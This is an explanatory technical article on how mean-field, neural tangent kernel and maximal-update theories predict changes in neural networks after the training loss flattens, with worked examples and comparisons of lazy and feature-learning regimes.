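# Predicting what gradient descent does after the training loss goes flat: mean-field and wide-network methods

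## What can change in a network after its training loss goes flat

Mean-field and wide-network methods predict mathematically how a neural network changes during training. They treat each layer as if it had a very large number of neurons, which makes the equations of training much simpler. They can be used to predict what happens late in training, when the training loss is flat but the weights are still changing.

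A neural network computes an output from an input by means of adjustable numbers, its weights, and training sets those weights from examples. Two layers are enough to show most of what can happen late on. The network that Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, analyze takes an input x with d coordinates, feeds it to N hidden neurons and averages the results:

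f(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ aᵢ σ(wᵢ · x)

Given an input x, neuron i computes σ(wᵢ · x), where wᵢ is its vector of first-layer weights and σ is a fixed nonlinear function. The network's output is the average of aᵢσ(wᵢ · x) over all N neurons, where aᵢ is neuron i's second-layer weight and N is the network's width. The N values σ(wᵢ · x) are the hidden representation of x. The targets in this example depend on the input only through a single direction u, so that y = φ(u · x) plus noise. This is called a single-index model. To do well on new inputs, the network has to turn its first-layer weights toward u.

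The training loss measures how badly the network does on its n training examples. Here it is half the average squared error, (1/2n) Σⱼ rⱼ², where rⱼ = f(xⱼ) − yⱼ. The residual is the list of all n errors rⱼ. The test loss is the same average over new examples. For classification, the loss is usually the cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability.

Gradient descent lowers the training loss by moving all the weights a small step at a time in the direction of steepest decrease. If the steps become infinitely small, the weights follow a smooth path in a continuous time t, and this idealization is gradient flow. For the two-layer network the slope of the loss with respect to one neuron's first-layer weights is

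(1/n) Σⱼ rⱼ · (aᵢ/N) σ′(wᵢ · xⱼ) xⱼ

This expression leaves out a correction that keeps each wᵢ at length one. Every term contains a residual, so examples with larger errors pull harder on the weights, and this pull would vanish if every residual were exactly zero.

### Three ways for a loss to be flat

The late phase is the part of training after the training loss has flattened. A flat curve can mean rather different things, though.

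The loss may have gone flat near zero because the network has fitted its data. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, define the terminal phase as starting at the epoch (one pass through the training data) when the network first classifies every training example correctly. In practice they used 99.9% accuracy, or 99.6% for the large ImageNet collection, because a few labels in these datasets are wrong. The cross-entropy is still positive then, and it approaches zero only if the outputs grow without bound, so the weights can keep growing throughout training. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, showed that for a two-layer network of the kind they cover, the loss falls like 1/(t log t) and the overall size of the weights grows like the square root of log t,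 where t is training time. The weights therefore grow by only about 40% between t = 1,000 and t = 1,000,000.

The loss may instead level off above zero. One cause is noise in the targets. If every step uses fresh noisy examples, no network can bring its average loss below the noise level. The optimizer can also be the cause. Kumar (2026), in *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?*, studied an idealized version of Muon, an optimizer whose step length does not shrink as the gradient shrinks. Near a minimum such steps overshoot, and the loss alternates between two values for thousands of steps while its average stays flat or rises. In all 33 network configurations tested, the input directions the network depended on either already matched the target's or were still turning toward them. On a simpler linear version of the problem, ordinary gradient descent with a stable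 step size reached zero loss, so at least in that version the optimizer, not the task, kept the loss above zero.

The flat stretch may also be a temporary plateau, with another fall to come. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained a one-layer transformer (the architecture behind language models) to add neighbouring numbers in a sequence of 16. Between steps 50 and 150 the loss hardly fell, but the model's attention, which sets how heavily it weights each earlier position, shifted steadily onto the correct positions. When they multiplied the attention at those positions by ten from the start of training, the model converged sooner, and when they scaled it down, the plateau lasted longer. This is decent evidence that the shift in attention ended the plateau.

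Nobody can tell from a flat loss curve alone whether the loss will fall again. In Montanari and Urbani's network, when the targets are noisy and the weights outnumber the examples, the training error falls quickly at first, then very slowly for a long time, and finally goes to zero at times comparable to N. Someone who stopped training during the slow stretch would probably have concluded that the error would fall no further.

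### The changes researchers have found

Five kinds of late change come up repeatedly.

- Generalization can arrive late, an effect with the name grokking. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a small transformer on half of the table for division modulo 97; it had nearly perfect training accuracy within 1,000 steps and needed close to a million to do as well on the other half. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, produced a similar delay in a two-layer network under plain gradient descent.
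- Classification margins can grow. The normalized margin is the smallest amount by which the network gets any training example right, adjusted for the overall size of the weights, and Lyu and Li observed it still rising after 10,000 epochs on handwritten digits, though very slowly.
- Classes can tighten. Papyan and colleagues found, across three architectures and seven image datasets, that the last-layer representations of images from one class shrink toward a single point, a pattern they named neural collapse.
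- Overfitting can set in. Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, trained language models repeatedly on the same 10 to 100 million tokens of text, and the loss on held-out text was lowest after roughly 9 to 14 epochs and then rose.
- Learned features can fade. In a two-layer network trained on fresh data at every step, Imai, Nishiyama and Imaizumi (2026), in *Dichotomy of Feature Learning and Unlearning*, found conditions under which the first-layer weights turn quickly toward the target direction u and then slowly lose it again.

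The language-model case fits the late phase only loosely, since the training loss in those runs was still falling when the held-out loss began to rise. It belongs here because the rise was not visible in the training curve.

Some of these changes help and others do harm, so neither "train longer" nor "stop early" works as a general rule. There is also evidence that late changes are common in realistic networks, not just in those built to display them. *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (2024) describes a distinct stage of training in which representations keep changing while the network fits its training data perfectly. These changes do seem to have limits. In *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025) tracked two standard image classifiers during training using the neural tangent kernel, which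 measures how an update on one example changes the output on another. After an early, erratic period, the kernel kept changing, but only within a narrow range of directions, which may make the later part of training somewhat easier to predict.

### Why the loss curve cannot show them

The training loss depends only on the network's outputs for the training inputs, and many different settings of the weights give the same outputs there. If the input has more coordinates than there are training examples, some direction v is at right angles to every training input. Adding v to a neuron's weights wᵢ leaves each product wᵢ · xⱼ unchanged, so the training outputs and the loss stay the same. On a new input x, v · x is generally not zero, so the prediction can change by any amount. Networks with more weights than examples usually have similar freedom, though in less simple forms.

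Two networks can also have similar accuracy but different representations. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) reports on five pairs of networks whose members had different training histories, followed by 50,000 updates of common training. By the end, networks with one history averaged 98.48% accuracy and those with the other averaged 98.32%, and the members of a pair disagreed on about 3% of predictions. The measured difference between their representations was somewhat larger than at 10,000 updates. With only five pairs, that increase could be chance, but the difference had not shrunk toward zero.

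Even where a change does affect the loss, the effect can be too small to notice. In Kumar's linear examples, the loss is a sum Σₖ μₖ zₖ², where zₖ is the remaining error of the weights along direction k and μₖ is a coefficient set by the data. Suppose there are two directions, with μ₁ = 1 and μ₂ = 0.0001, and the optimizer bounces between z₁ = 0.15 and z₁ = −0.15. The bouncing alone contributes 0.0225 to the loss. If the error along the second direction shrinks from 1 to 0, the loss falls by only 0.0001, less than half a percent of its value. But if the target lies along that direction and has length one, the squared cosine between the weights and the target rises from 0 to about 0.98 while the loss looks flat.

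Plotting the test loss as well would show delayed generalization and overfitting once they happen, but it gives little warning beforehand and doesn't show what changed inside the network. To see that, one has to measure the network's internals directly, for instance the angle between the weights and the target direction, or the spread of each class in the last hidden layer.

### Why many neurons help

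A single neuron's path through training depends on its random starting weights. If N neurons start from independent random draws, the chance variation in their average shrinks like 1/√N, so having 100 times as many neurons reduces that variation to a tenth. The pressure of a gas is steady for the same reason, because it averages over many molecules. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) compares very large networks to the limit in which such fluctuations vanish.

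The averages also stay predictable during training, although this is less obvious because the neurons then affect one another. In the two-layer network, the formula for the slope shows that they do so only through the residual, which depends on the neurons only through their average. Each of the N neurons contributes about 1/N of that average, so when N is large, no single neuron noticeably changes the pull that moves them all. If the average is predictable at one moment, so is this pull, and so is the average a moment later.

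Sirignano and Spiliopoulos (2018), in *Mean Field Analysis of Neural Networks*, proved that as the width of a network with one hidden layer and the number of training steps grow together, the distribution of the neurons' weights approaches the solution of a deterministic equation, and the neurons become independent of one another. Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018), in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, compared the solution of such an equation with a network of 800 neurons trained to tell apart two clouds of points in 40 dimensions, with the same centre but different spreads. At successive times during training, a histogram of the lengths of the 800 weight vectors closely matched the curve they obtained by solving the equation.

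These methods describe the population of neurons and cannot predict what a particular neuron will do. This rarely matters for late changes, because test loss, class spread and average alignment are population quantities. The scaling of a wide network's output determines whether its hidden representation changes during training. Under some scalings training is "lazy", meaning that the outputs change while the representation stays almost fixed. For these methods to capture late changes, the network must also be wide relative to the length of training. Overfitting in Montanari and Urbani's network begins at times comparable to N, so if we make N infinite and then examine any fixed time, we will find no overfitting.

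### What counts as a prediction

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, want a theory of training to make quantitative claims that simple, repeatable measurements can check, and to state where it breaks down. For the late phase, this means predicting which quantity will change, in which direction, and over what time scale.

Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, bound the time classes take to tighten. Let η be the step size and λ the strength of weight decay, a term in the loss that pulls all weights toward zero. By their theorem, the training loss falls below a small value ε₁ within a number of steps of order (1/η) log(1/ε₁). The spread within classes falls to a small level set by ε₂ within a number of order (1/(λη)) log(1/ε₂). Ignoring the logarithms, the second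 time is longer by a factor of 1/λ, so with λ = 0.01 the classes may tighten a hundred times later than the network fits its data. In their experiments on handwritten digits, stronger weight decay made the classes tighten sooner. This supports the trend more than the formula, because the theorem gives only an upper limit on the time and assumes smooth neurons and plain gradient descent, whereas the experiments used neurons with a kink and a different optimizer.

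In Montanari and Urbani's result, the test error rises at times comparable to the network's width N, so doubling the width should roughly double the wait before the rise. But Yang and colleagues found that their larger language models reached the best held-out loss in fewer epochs. The two findings need not conflict, because Montanari and Urbani let the number of examples grow in step with the width, while Yang and colleagues compared model sizes on a fixed body of text. To use a time scale, one has to know what stays fixed as the network grows.

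## Choosing how the output is scaled with width

Of everything that can stay fixed or grow along with the width, the strength of the output comes first, because it decides whether training is lazy. One extra factor in the two-layer network makes the choice visible:

f(x) = (α/N) Σᵢ aᵢ σ(wᵢ · x)

The output scale α multiplies the average of the neuron outputs. As the width N grows, the network approaches the mean-field limit if α stays fixed, for example at 1, and the lazy limit if α grows like √N. A network can fit its training data in either limit, but only the mean-field limit can describe late changes in the representation.

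### How far each weight has to move

Suppose the weights start at random values of order one, with aᵢ as often negative as positive, and the output has to change by about one to fit the data. If every neuron shifts its own output by a small amount s in the helpful direction, the network's output changes by N · (α/N) · s = αs. A shift of about 1/α per neuron is therefore enough. For N = 10,000, leaving out constant factors, the sizes are:

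| | Mean-field scaling, α = 1 | Lazy scaling, α = √N = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Output before training | 0.01 | 1 |
| Factor α/N on each neuron's output | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Change in each weight | 1 | 0.01 |
| Resulting change in the network's output | 1 | 1 |

In the lazy scaling, each weight therefore moves about 1% as far as in the mean-field scaling. Geiger, Petrini and Wyart (2020), in *A Phase Diagram for Deep Learning*, explain that these tiny changes add constructively, which is enough to change the output but not its gradient. (Their α is the output scale used here divided by √N. Papers differ on this, so their numbers may not be directly comparable.) Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, derived the same sizes from gradient descent itself. After any fixed number of steps, a typical hidden neuron's output has changed by order 1/√N in the lazy scaling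 and by order one in the mean-field scaling.

Lazy training comes from a large α rather than from large width, so even a network with 50 neurons can be lazy. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, proved that essentially any smooth model whose initial output is zero becomes lazy when α is large, because its weights move by only order 1/α over a fixed training time. If the loss is the squared error and the model has enough weights to adjust every training output independently, their bound holds for all times, so the model stays lazy through the late phase too. This stronger theorem does not cover the cross-entropy, under which the weights can keep growing.

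*Demystifying Lazy Training of Neural Networks from a Macroscopic Viewpoint* (Li, Luo and Zhou, 2024) shows that multi-layer networks become lazy at infinite width if the output scale α grows like any positive power of N, even if it grows more slowly than √N. The mean-field scaling therefore lies on the boundary of the lazy regime. At realistic widths the change is gradual. With N = 10,000 and α = N^0.1, which is about 2.5, each weight still moves about 40% as far as it would with α = 1, which is too far to count as lazy. A network with α fixed at 100 has a mean-field limit as N grows, yet its weights barely move. The value of α therefore matters, as well as how it grows with N.

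### The tangent kernel and the linearized model

If θ stands for all the weights together, the neural tangent kernel (NTK) is the inner product of two gradients of the output:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

where ∇ means the gradient with respect to θ. Under gradient flow on the squared error, the output on any input x changes at the rate

df(x)/dt = −(1/n) Σⱼ K(x, xⱼ) rⱼ

This equation holds for every network at every width. It is usually hard to solve because K depends on the weights and so changes during training. Jacot and colleagues introduced the kernel in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018). According to the summary of their theorem in *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019), K approaches a fixed kernel as the layers widen, for all times up to a set bound.

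With K fixed, the network behaves like its own first-order expansion around the initial weights θ₀:

f_lin(x) = f₀(x) + ∇f₀(x) · (θ − θ₀)

This is the linearized model, which is linear in the weights but usually not in the input x. The next term of the expansion involves the square of each weight's movement, so in the two-layer network it is at most of order N · (α/N) · (1/α)² = 1/α. At α = 100, the correction is about 1% or less.

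Linear models have exact solutions. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, wrote down the whole course of training for the squared error. In the notation used here, the residual on the training set is

r(t) = exp(−K₀t/n) r(0)

where K₀ is the n × n matrix of initial kernel values between training examples. The part of the residual along an eigenvector of K₀ with eigenvalue λ shrinks like exp(−λt/n). If one eigenvalue is a thousand times smaller than another, the network takes a thousand times as long to fit the corresponding part of the target. The lazy limit can therefore predict slow, late changes in the outputs, including the test loss.

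It cannot predict late changes in the representation. Each σ(wᵢ · x) moves by only order 1/√N, and so do averages over neurons such as

(1/N) Σᵢ σ(wᵢ · x) σ(wᵢ · x′)

which measures how similar the representations of two inputs are. The output escapes this because the factor α magnifies the small shifts, but nothing magnifies them in the similarity between inputs or in the alignment of the weights with the target direction u. At leading order, the lazy limit has every class as spread out at the end of training as at the start. If classes tighten late in a real network, or its neurons turn toward u, the cause lies in something this limit leaves out.

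Yang and Hu showed how much the choice of scaling can matter in practice by computing both limits exactly for Word2Vec, an early method that learns a vector for each word from text. In the lazy limit, the vectors for large US cities and for states were essentially random, while in the feature-learning limit, cities separated from states. Finite networks came closer to the feature-learning result as they grew wider. The exact calculation relied on networks without a nonlinear function σ, so the test is cleaner than most but also simpler.

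### Fair comparisons between output scales

Both gradients in K contain a factor of α, so K is proportional to α². At the same learning rate, a network with α = 100 would fit its data 10,000 times as fast as one with α = 1, if it trained stably at all. A change could then appear late in one network and early in the other only because they trained at different speeds. Dividing the learning rate by α² removes this difference. Kumar and colleagues did this when they varied the output scale to induce grokking. They also subtracted the network's initial output, which a large α would otherwise magnify.

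Width also affects how fast the network trains. In the two-layer network, K is α²/N times an average over neurons, so the learning rate should be proportional to N/α². This rate is constant in the lazy scaling and grows with N in the mean-field scaling. Without the increase, a wider mean-field network would train more slowly.

Increasing the initial weights also makes a network lazier, even if α stays fixed. If σ is the rectified linear function max(0, z), multiplying all the initial weights of a two-layer network by 3 multiplies its output by 9. Chizat and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to multiplying α by 9, apart from the speed of training. In a network with q such layers and no additive constants, multiplying the weights by c is equivalent to multiplying α by c to the power q, so the effect is much stronger in deep networks. They trained two-layer networks on 100-dimensional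 inputs, with targets generated by a three-neuron network. Test performance worsened as the initial weights grew, then levelled off at the performance of the linearized model.

Smaller labels do the same. Write the output as αh(x) and divide every label y by c. The squared error on one example is then

(αh − y/c)² = (1/c²)(cαh − y)²

The right-hand side is 1/c² times the error of a network with output scale cα and the original labels. In gradient descent, this factor has the same effect as dividing the learning rate by c², which is exactly the correction for the larger scale. Rescaling the targets before training therefore changes how much the representation will move.

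Chizat and colleagues combine these influences into one number:

κ = ‖f₀ − y‖ · ‖∇²f₀‖ / ‖∇f₀‖²

Here f₀ and y are the lists of initial outputs and targets, and ∇²f₀ contains the second derivatives with respect to the weights. If κ is far below one, the outputs can reach the targets before the gradients change noticeably. A small κ is sufficient for lazy training but not necessary, so a large κ doesn't determine whether training is lazy.

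### Deep networks

Each layer of a deep network has its own scaling, and standard parametrization, the default in common software, does not lead to the mean-field limit. It starts the weights between two hidden layers at order 1/√N. Each gradient step then adds a change that lines up with the previous layer's activity, so the sum of that layer's N contributions grows like N, rather than like √N as it would if their signs were random. Yang and Hu showed that the output therefore blows up after a single step unless the learning rate shrinks like 1/N. At that rate, each hidden neuron changes by only order 1/√N per step, and the network is lazy. *Unlocking Feature Learning in Gated Delta Networks at Scale* (2026) reports the same problem in a recent family of sequence models.

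Their remedy, the maximal-update parametrization (μP), divides the output by a further √N, so the learning rate need not shrink with width. It also multiplies the first layer's updates by N, since that layer would otherwise stay frozen. Every layer then changes its neurons' activity by order one. Yang and Hu proved that μP is the only stable scaling of its kind in which every layer learns as much as it can, up to rearrangements that leave training unchanged. With one hidden layer, μP reduces to the mean-field scaling, and some papers use the two names interchangeably. When Yang and Hu trained networks with two hidden layers on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, the largest usable learning rate fell like 1/N under standard parametrization and stayed constant under μP.

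Yang and Hu considered every way of scaling each layer's multiplier and initial weights, and the learning rate, by powers of N. They proved, for two smooth choices of σ, that if training is stable and the output changes, an infinitely wide network either learns features or follows a fixed kernel, but not both. One consequence is that the initial output of a feature-learning network must be zero in the limit, which is consistent with the 0.01 in the table.

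They calculated what happens in such a limit using Tensor Programs, a technique that writes all of training as a list of matrix multiplications and functions applied to each neuron separately. In a very wide layer, the neurons' activities behave like independent draws from a common distribution, and fixed rules give the distribution at each line from those at earlier lines. Averages over neurons become expected values, and multiplying by a random matrix produces Gaussian numbers. A correction is necessary because gradient descent sends errors backward through the same matrices that carried the activities forward. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extends the method to other architectures and to adaptive optimizers, which adjust the step size for each weight.

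For any fixed number of training steps, the network's output on each input is guaranteed to converge to the calculated value as N grows. This does not establish how wide a network must be to match the limit late in training. It also does not cover changes that take more steps to appear as N grows, such as the overfitting that Montanari and Urbani found. With two or more hidden layers, the calculation requires more computation as training goes on, because the formula for each step contains a sum over all earlier steps.

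Two later papers make the guarantee more useful. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) proves that, for deep linear networks, the best learning rate for a given number of steps approaches a nonzero constant as the width grows. This makes it reasonable to compare networks of different widths step by step. In *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks*, Yao, Wu and Gao (2025) let the depth L grow too, in networks where each layer adds a small correction to the one before. After 30 epochs on CIFAR-10, the gap between their trained networks and the limit shrank roughly like 1/L + 1/N. This is encouraging, but 30 epochs is not long training.

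### Telling which limit describes a trained network

The parametrization alone does not determine which limit applies. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) notes that most practical networks still use standard parametrization, which is lazy at infinite width with small steps, and suggests that they learn features because their width is finite and their steps are larger. Lee and colleagues found that linearized models closely matched real networks, including a wide version of a standard image classifier. But Chizat and colleagues found that commonly used image networks performed worse once a large α made them lazy, which makes lazy training an unlikely explanation of their usual success. These results are compatible because a network can be lazy or learn features depending on its width, scale and step size, so one has to measure which it does.

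The simplest measurement is the relative weight movement, ‖θ(t) − θ₀‖/‖θ₀‖, in each layer. Lee and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers on 128 handwritten digits for 131,072 steps. As the width N grew, the relative movement fell like 1/√N in the input and output layers and like 1/N in the middle ones. In a two-layer network, relative movement of order one is good evidence against laziness, but in the middle layers of a deep network the movement can be small even when training isn't lazy. Under μP, training changes each middle-layer weight by order 1/N from a starting size of order 1/√N, so the relative movement is only about 1% at N = 10,000 even though the representation changes completely.

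Kernel change is a better guide. Measuring it means computing K on a few hundred examples at the start of training and again at time t, then taking ‖K(t) − K(0)‖/‖K(0)‖. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) defines lazy training as training with a constant kernel and rich training as training with a changing one. For two-layer linear networks, it writes K directly in terms of the hidden representations. K can also change because the weights grow without changing direction, so it helps to scale both kernels to the same overall size before comparing them.

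Measurements of the kernel have to continue into the late phase of training. *Get rich quick* (2024) analyzes small networks whose layers start at very different sizes. While one kind of imbalance leaves the kernel without noticeable change throughout training, the opposite kind changes it dramatically, but only later, when the weights turn toward the target. Anyone who measured the second network only early would call it lazy and miss the change they were trying to predict.

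Measuring the kernel change at a single width doesn't show which limit applies, because a 5% change could persist at infinite width or shrink to zero. Training at several widths, say 250, 1,000 and 4,000, can distinguish these cases. If the change falls by half or more each time the width quadruples, the lazy limit applies, and any late change in representation is a finite-width effect that its equations don't describe. If the change levels off at a nonzero value, the mean-field equations apply, and a small value suggests a large but fixed α.

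The output scale and learning rate must follow the same rule at every width. Karkada (2024), in *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes*, warns that some experiments kept the output scale constant while varying the width, and so drifted from one regime toward the other. For instance, with α fixed at 30, a network of 900 neurons has exactly the lazy scaling α = √N, while a network of a million neurons is much closer to the mean-field scaling.

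## Finding what still moves the weights

Measuring the kernel late in training shows whether it is changing, but predicting how long the change will last requires knowing its cause. Under gradient flow on the squared error, the cause is always the residual.

### The residual and kernel equations

Gradient flow moves the weights at the rate

dθ/dt = −(1/n) Σⱼ rⱼ ∇f(xⱼ)

By the chain rule, any smooth quantity Q that depends on the weights then changes at the rate

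dQ/dt = −(1/n) Σⱼ rⱼ ∇Q · ∇f(xⱼ)

If Q is the output on training example xᵢ, this is the output equation already given, written for the residual:

drᵢ/dt = −(1/n) Σⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ) rⱼ

If Q is the kernel itself, it becomes

dK(x, x′)/dt = −(1/n) Σⱼ K₃(x, x′, xⱼ) rⱼ

Here K₃(x, x′, x″) = ∇K(x, x′) · ∇f(x″) is a third-order tensor, an array with three indices. It measures how much an update aimed at one example changes the kernel between two others. The rate of change of K₃ depends in the same way on a fourth-order tensor K₄, and so on without end. Huang and Yau (2019), in *Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks and Neural Tangent Hierarchy*, derived this chain of equations for deep networks and named it the neural tangent hierarchy.

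Every equation in the chain contains the residual as a factor. So does the equation for a hidden neuron's output σ(wᵢ · x), which is another choice of Q. Once every residual is zero, the outputs, the kernel and the hidden representation stop changing.

The weights can also stop moving while the loss is positive, so a loss that levels off above zero doesn't prove that they are still moving. If two identical inputs have the labels 0 and 1, the best possible output is ½, and the residuals ½ and −½ contribute equal and opposite gradients, which cancel. This pattern of residuals is an eigenvector of the kernel matrix with eigenvalue zero.

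Nor does a nearly flat loss prove that the weights have stopped. Under gradient flow, the loss L falls at a rate equal to the squared speed of the weights:

dL/dt = −‖dθ/dt‖²

If the loss falls by only 0.000001 per unit of time, the weights still move at a speed of 0.001. After 1,000 units of time, they may have moved a distance of 1, while the loss has fallen by 0.001. In general, if the loss falls by ΔL over a time T, the weights can move by at most √(T · ΔL), which is large if T is long enough.

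### An example with two kernel modes

The slowest movement comes from directions in which the kernel has small eigenvalues. Suppose that the targets have components along only two eigenvectors, or modes, of K/n. The eigenvalues are 1 and 0.001, the target's coefficients are 1 and 0.1, and the network's output starts at zero. With a constant kernel, the two components of the residual have sizes e^(−t) and 0.1e^(−0.001t), and the loss is

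L(t) = ½ (e^(−2t) + 0.01e^(−0.002t))

The time-integrated residual is the total area under the two residual curves. The fast mode eventually contributes 1/1 = 1 to this area, and the slow mode contributes 0.1/0.001 = 100.

| Time t | Loss | Time-integrated residual so far | Weight movement along the slow mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.505 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.0049 | 2.0 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 0.0041 | 10.5 | 0.30 |
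| 1,000 | 0.0007 | 64.2 | 2.0 |
| 5,000 | 0.0000002 | 100.3 | 3.1 |

By t = 10, the loss has fallen by 99%. Over the next 90 units of time it falls by less than 0.2% of its starting value, so it looks flat on an ordinary plot. Yet about 98% of the time-integrated residual (99 of 101 units) accumulates after t = 10.

The last column follows from the size of the gradients. The output's gradient along a mode with eigenvalue λ has length √λ, so fitting a coefficient c moves the weights a distance of c/√λ. That distance is 1 for the fast mode and about 3.2 for the slow one, so the weights move about three times as far after the loss flattens as before.

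If K₃ stays close to its initial value, the total change in the kernel is K₃ times the time-integrated residual, summed over modes. *Asymptotics of Wide Networks from Feynman Diagrams* (Dyer and Gur-Ari, 2019) computes this integral and the next correction, from K₄. In its formula, each mode's contribution through K₃ is proportional to c/λ, so a small eigenvalue λ makes the contribution larger. If K₃ were equally large along both modes, about 98% of this change would come after t = 10. That is probably too high, because K₃ contains the output's gradient, which is only 0.03 times as long for the slow mode. If this is the only difference between the modes, about three-quarters of the change comes after t = 10.

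Real data have many modes, so the loss is a sum of many exponentials. In *Universal scaling laws in the gradient descent training of neural networks*, Velikanov and Yarotsky (2021) showed that if the eigenvalues and the squared coefficients both shrink as powers of the mode's rank, the loss falls like t^(−ξ). They calculated ξ = 1/(d + 1) for a lazy two-layer network that learns to output 1 inside a region of d-dimensional space and 0 outside it. In four dimensions, halving the loss therefore means multiplying the total training time by 32. The loss followed the predicted slopes in their experiments in two and four dimensions, which used a width of 3,000 and 10,000 training points.

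Velikanov and Yarotsky treat the training set as effectively infinite. In that case, the time-integrated residual grows without limit for any ξ below 2, so the assumption of a constant kernel must eventually become doubtful at finite width. A similar slow tail can occur under mean-field scaling, because a network close to its final state also follows a linear equation, with the kernel computed at its final weights.

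### Other causes of late movement

With a finite training set, gradient flow on the squared error eventually finishes. Training can continue much longer if the loss, regularization or optimizer differs from this idealized case. In the table, η is the learning rate and λ_W is the strength of weight decay.

| What moves the weights | What to look for in a training run | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| Residual in weak kernel directions | The loss still falls steadily on logarithmic axes, and what remains of the residual lies along small eigenvalues | A time of about 1/λ for each eigenvalue λ |
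| Cross-entropy loss | Every training example is correct, but the outputs and weights keep growing | A similar amount of movement for each tenfold increase in time |
| Weight decay | The loss levels off above zero and falls again if decay is switched off | About 1/(ηλ_W) steps |
| Gradient noise | The loss fluctuates between batches, and the drift stops under full-batch training | About 1/η² steps |
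| Steps too large to settle | The loss jumps up and down from step to step and drops when the learning rate is cut | Until the largest eigenvalue of K/n falls below about 2/η |

With cross-entropy loss and two classes, the gradient has the same form as before, except that the probability the network gives to the wrong class replaces the residual's size. That probability is never exactly zero, and is about e^(−z) when the correct class leads by a margin z. With a constant kernel, z grows like log t and the wrong-class probability shrinks like 1/t, so the gradient accumulated over training grows like log t.

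Yu, Tian and Chen (2025), in *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems*, proved that under cross-entropy loss the kernel of a finite network must at some time differ from its infinite-width limit by at least λ₀/(2n²), however wide the network is, where λ₀ is the smallest eigenvalue of the limiting kernel matrix. If the kernel stayed close to its limit, the outputs on the training examples would grow to infinity. The weights would then have to grow, and the kernel would grow with them, which contradicts the assumption. They also saw the kernel drift in a network of width 2,000 trained on six points for 10,000 epochs, and in one of width 500 trained on handwritten digits for 100,000 epochs.

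With 1,000 examples, the theorem guarantees a difference of only λ₀/2,000,000 and gives no bound on when it appears. In a lazy network without weak kernel directions, each weight needs to shift by only about (log t)/√N to produce an output of size log t. At N = 10,000, the weights would move by order one only when log t reached about 100, and no training run lasts that long. Narrower networks, weaker kernel directions or a smaller output scale make the required time much shorter.

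Weight decay adds the term −λ_W ∇Q · θ to the rate of change of every quantity Q. It acts on a timescale of 1/(ηλ_W) steps, which is 10,000 steps for η = 0.1 and λ_W = 0.001. Training settles where the gradient of the data loss balances the decay toward zero, so some residual has to remain. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (Pracher, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) shows that a larger fraction of the target remains unfitted in directions with smaller eigenvalues, and that this residual keeps changing the kernel after the network has fitted its data.

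Pracher and colleagues point out that linear models with weight decay have the same timescale, although their features are fixed. A delay of this length is therefore not enough to show that the features changed. Measuring the kernel, again scaled to a fixed overall size, shows whether they did.

Gradient descent with finite steps adds a term to the kernel's change, proportional to η² and to products of two residuals. If the residual flips sign at every step or varies randomly around zero, its direct effect on the kernel averages out, but this added term remains. The weights can therefore drift even when the average residual is zero.

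According to *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (2021), training with a small learning rate η takes about 1/η steps to reach the set of weights with minimal loss, and noise then takes about 1/η² steps to move the weights along that set. For η = 0.01, these are on the order of 100 and 10,000 steps.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies a wide network whose training labels receive fresh noise of variance v at every step. The noise shrinks the first-layer weights, and the network leaves the lazy regime after about 1/(vη²√N) steps, up to a logarithmic factor. This time falls with the width N because Zhang and colleagues define leaving the lazy regime as the neurons having moved by 1/√N, a threshold that shrinks with width. At the same rate per step, a change of order one would take about 1/(vη²) steps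 at any width.

Each gradient descent step of size η multiplies the deviation along a mode with eigenvalue λ by 1 − ηλ, so the deviation grows if the step is too large. If ηλ = 1.99, the deviation flips sign and shrinks by 1% per step, so it takes hundreds of steps to become negligible. If ηλ = 2.01, it flips sign and grows by 1% per step until the kernel changes.

Restarting from a saved checkpoint with half the learning rate helps to tell these causes apart. The drift per step halves if the cause is weight decay or a remaining residual, but falls to roughly a quarter if the cause is noise. Another check is to compare the distance the weights have moved with the bound √(T · ΔL), where T is the learning rate times the number of steps and ΔL is the drop in the loss, including the decay penalty. If the distance exceeds the bound, noise or overshooting must have contributed.

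### How width slows the kernel

How much a remaining residual changes the kernel depends on the size of K₃. In the lazy scaling, each neuron's output is multiplied by 1/√N, so changing one neuron's weights changes the network's output by order 1/√N. It changes the kernel K by order 1/N, because K is an average over neurons. K₃ is the sum, over all N neurons, of the product of these two effects, which equals 1/√N times an average over neurons. At the start of training, every term in this average contains an odd power of aᵢ, so positive and negative terms nearly cancel and the average is of order 1/√N. K₃ is therefore of order 1/N.

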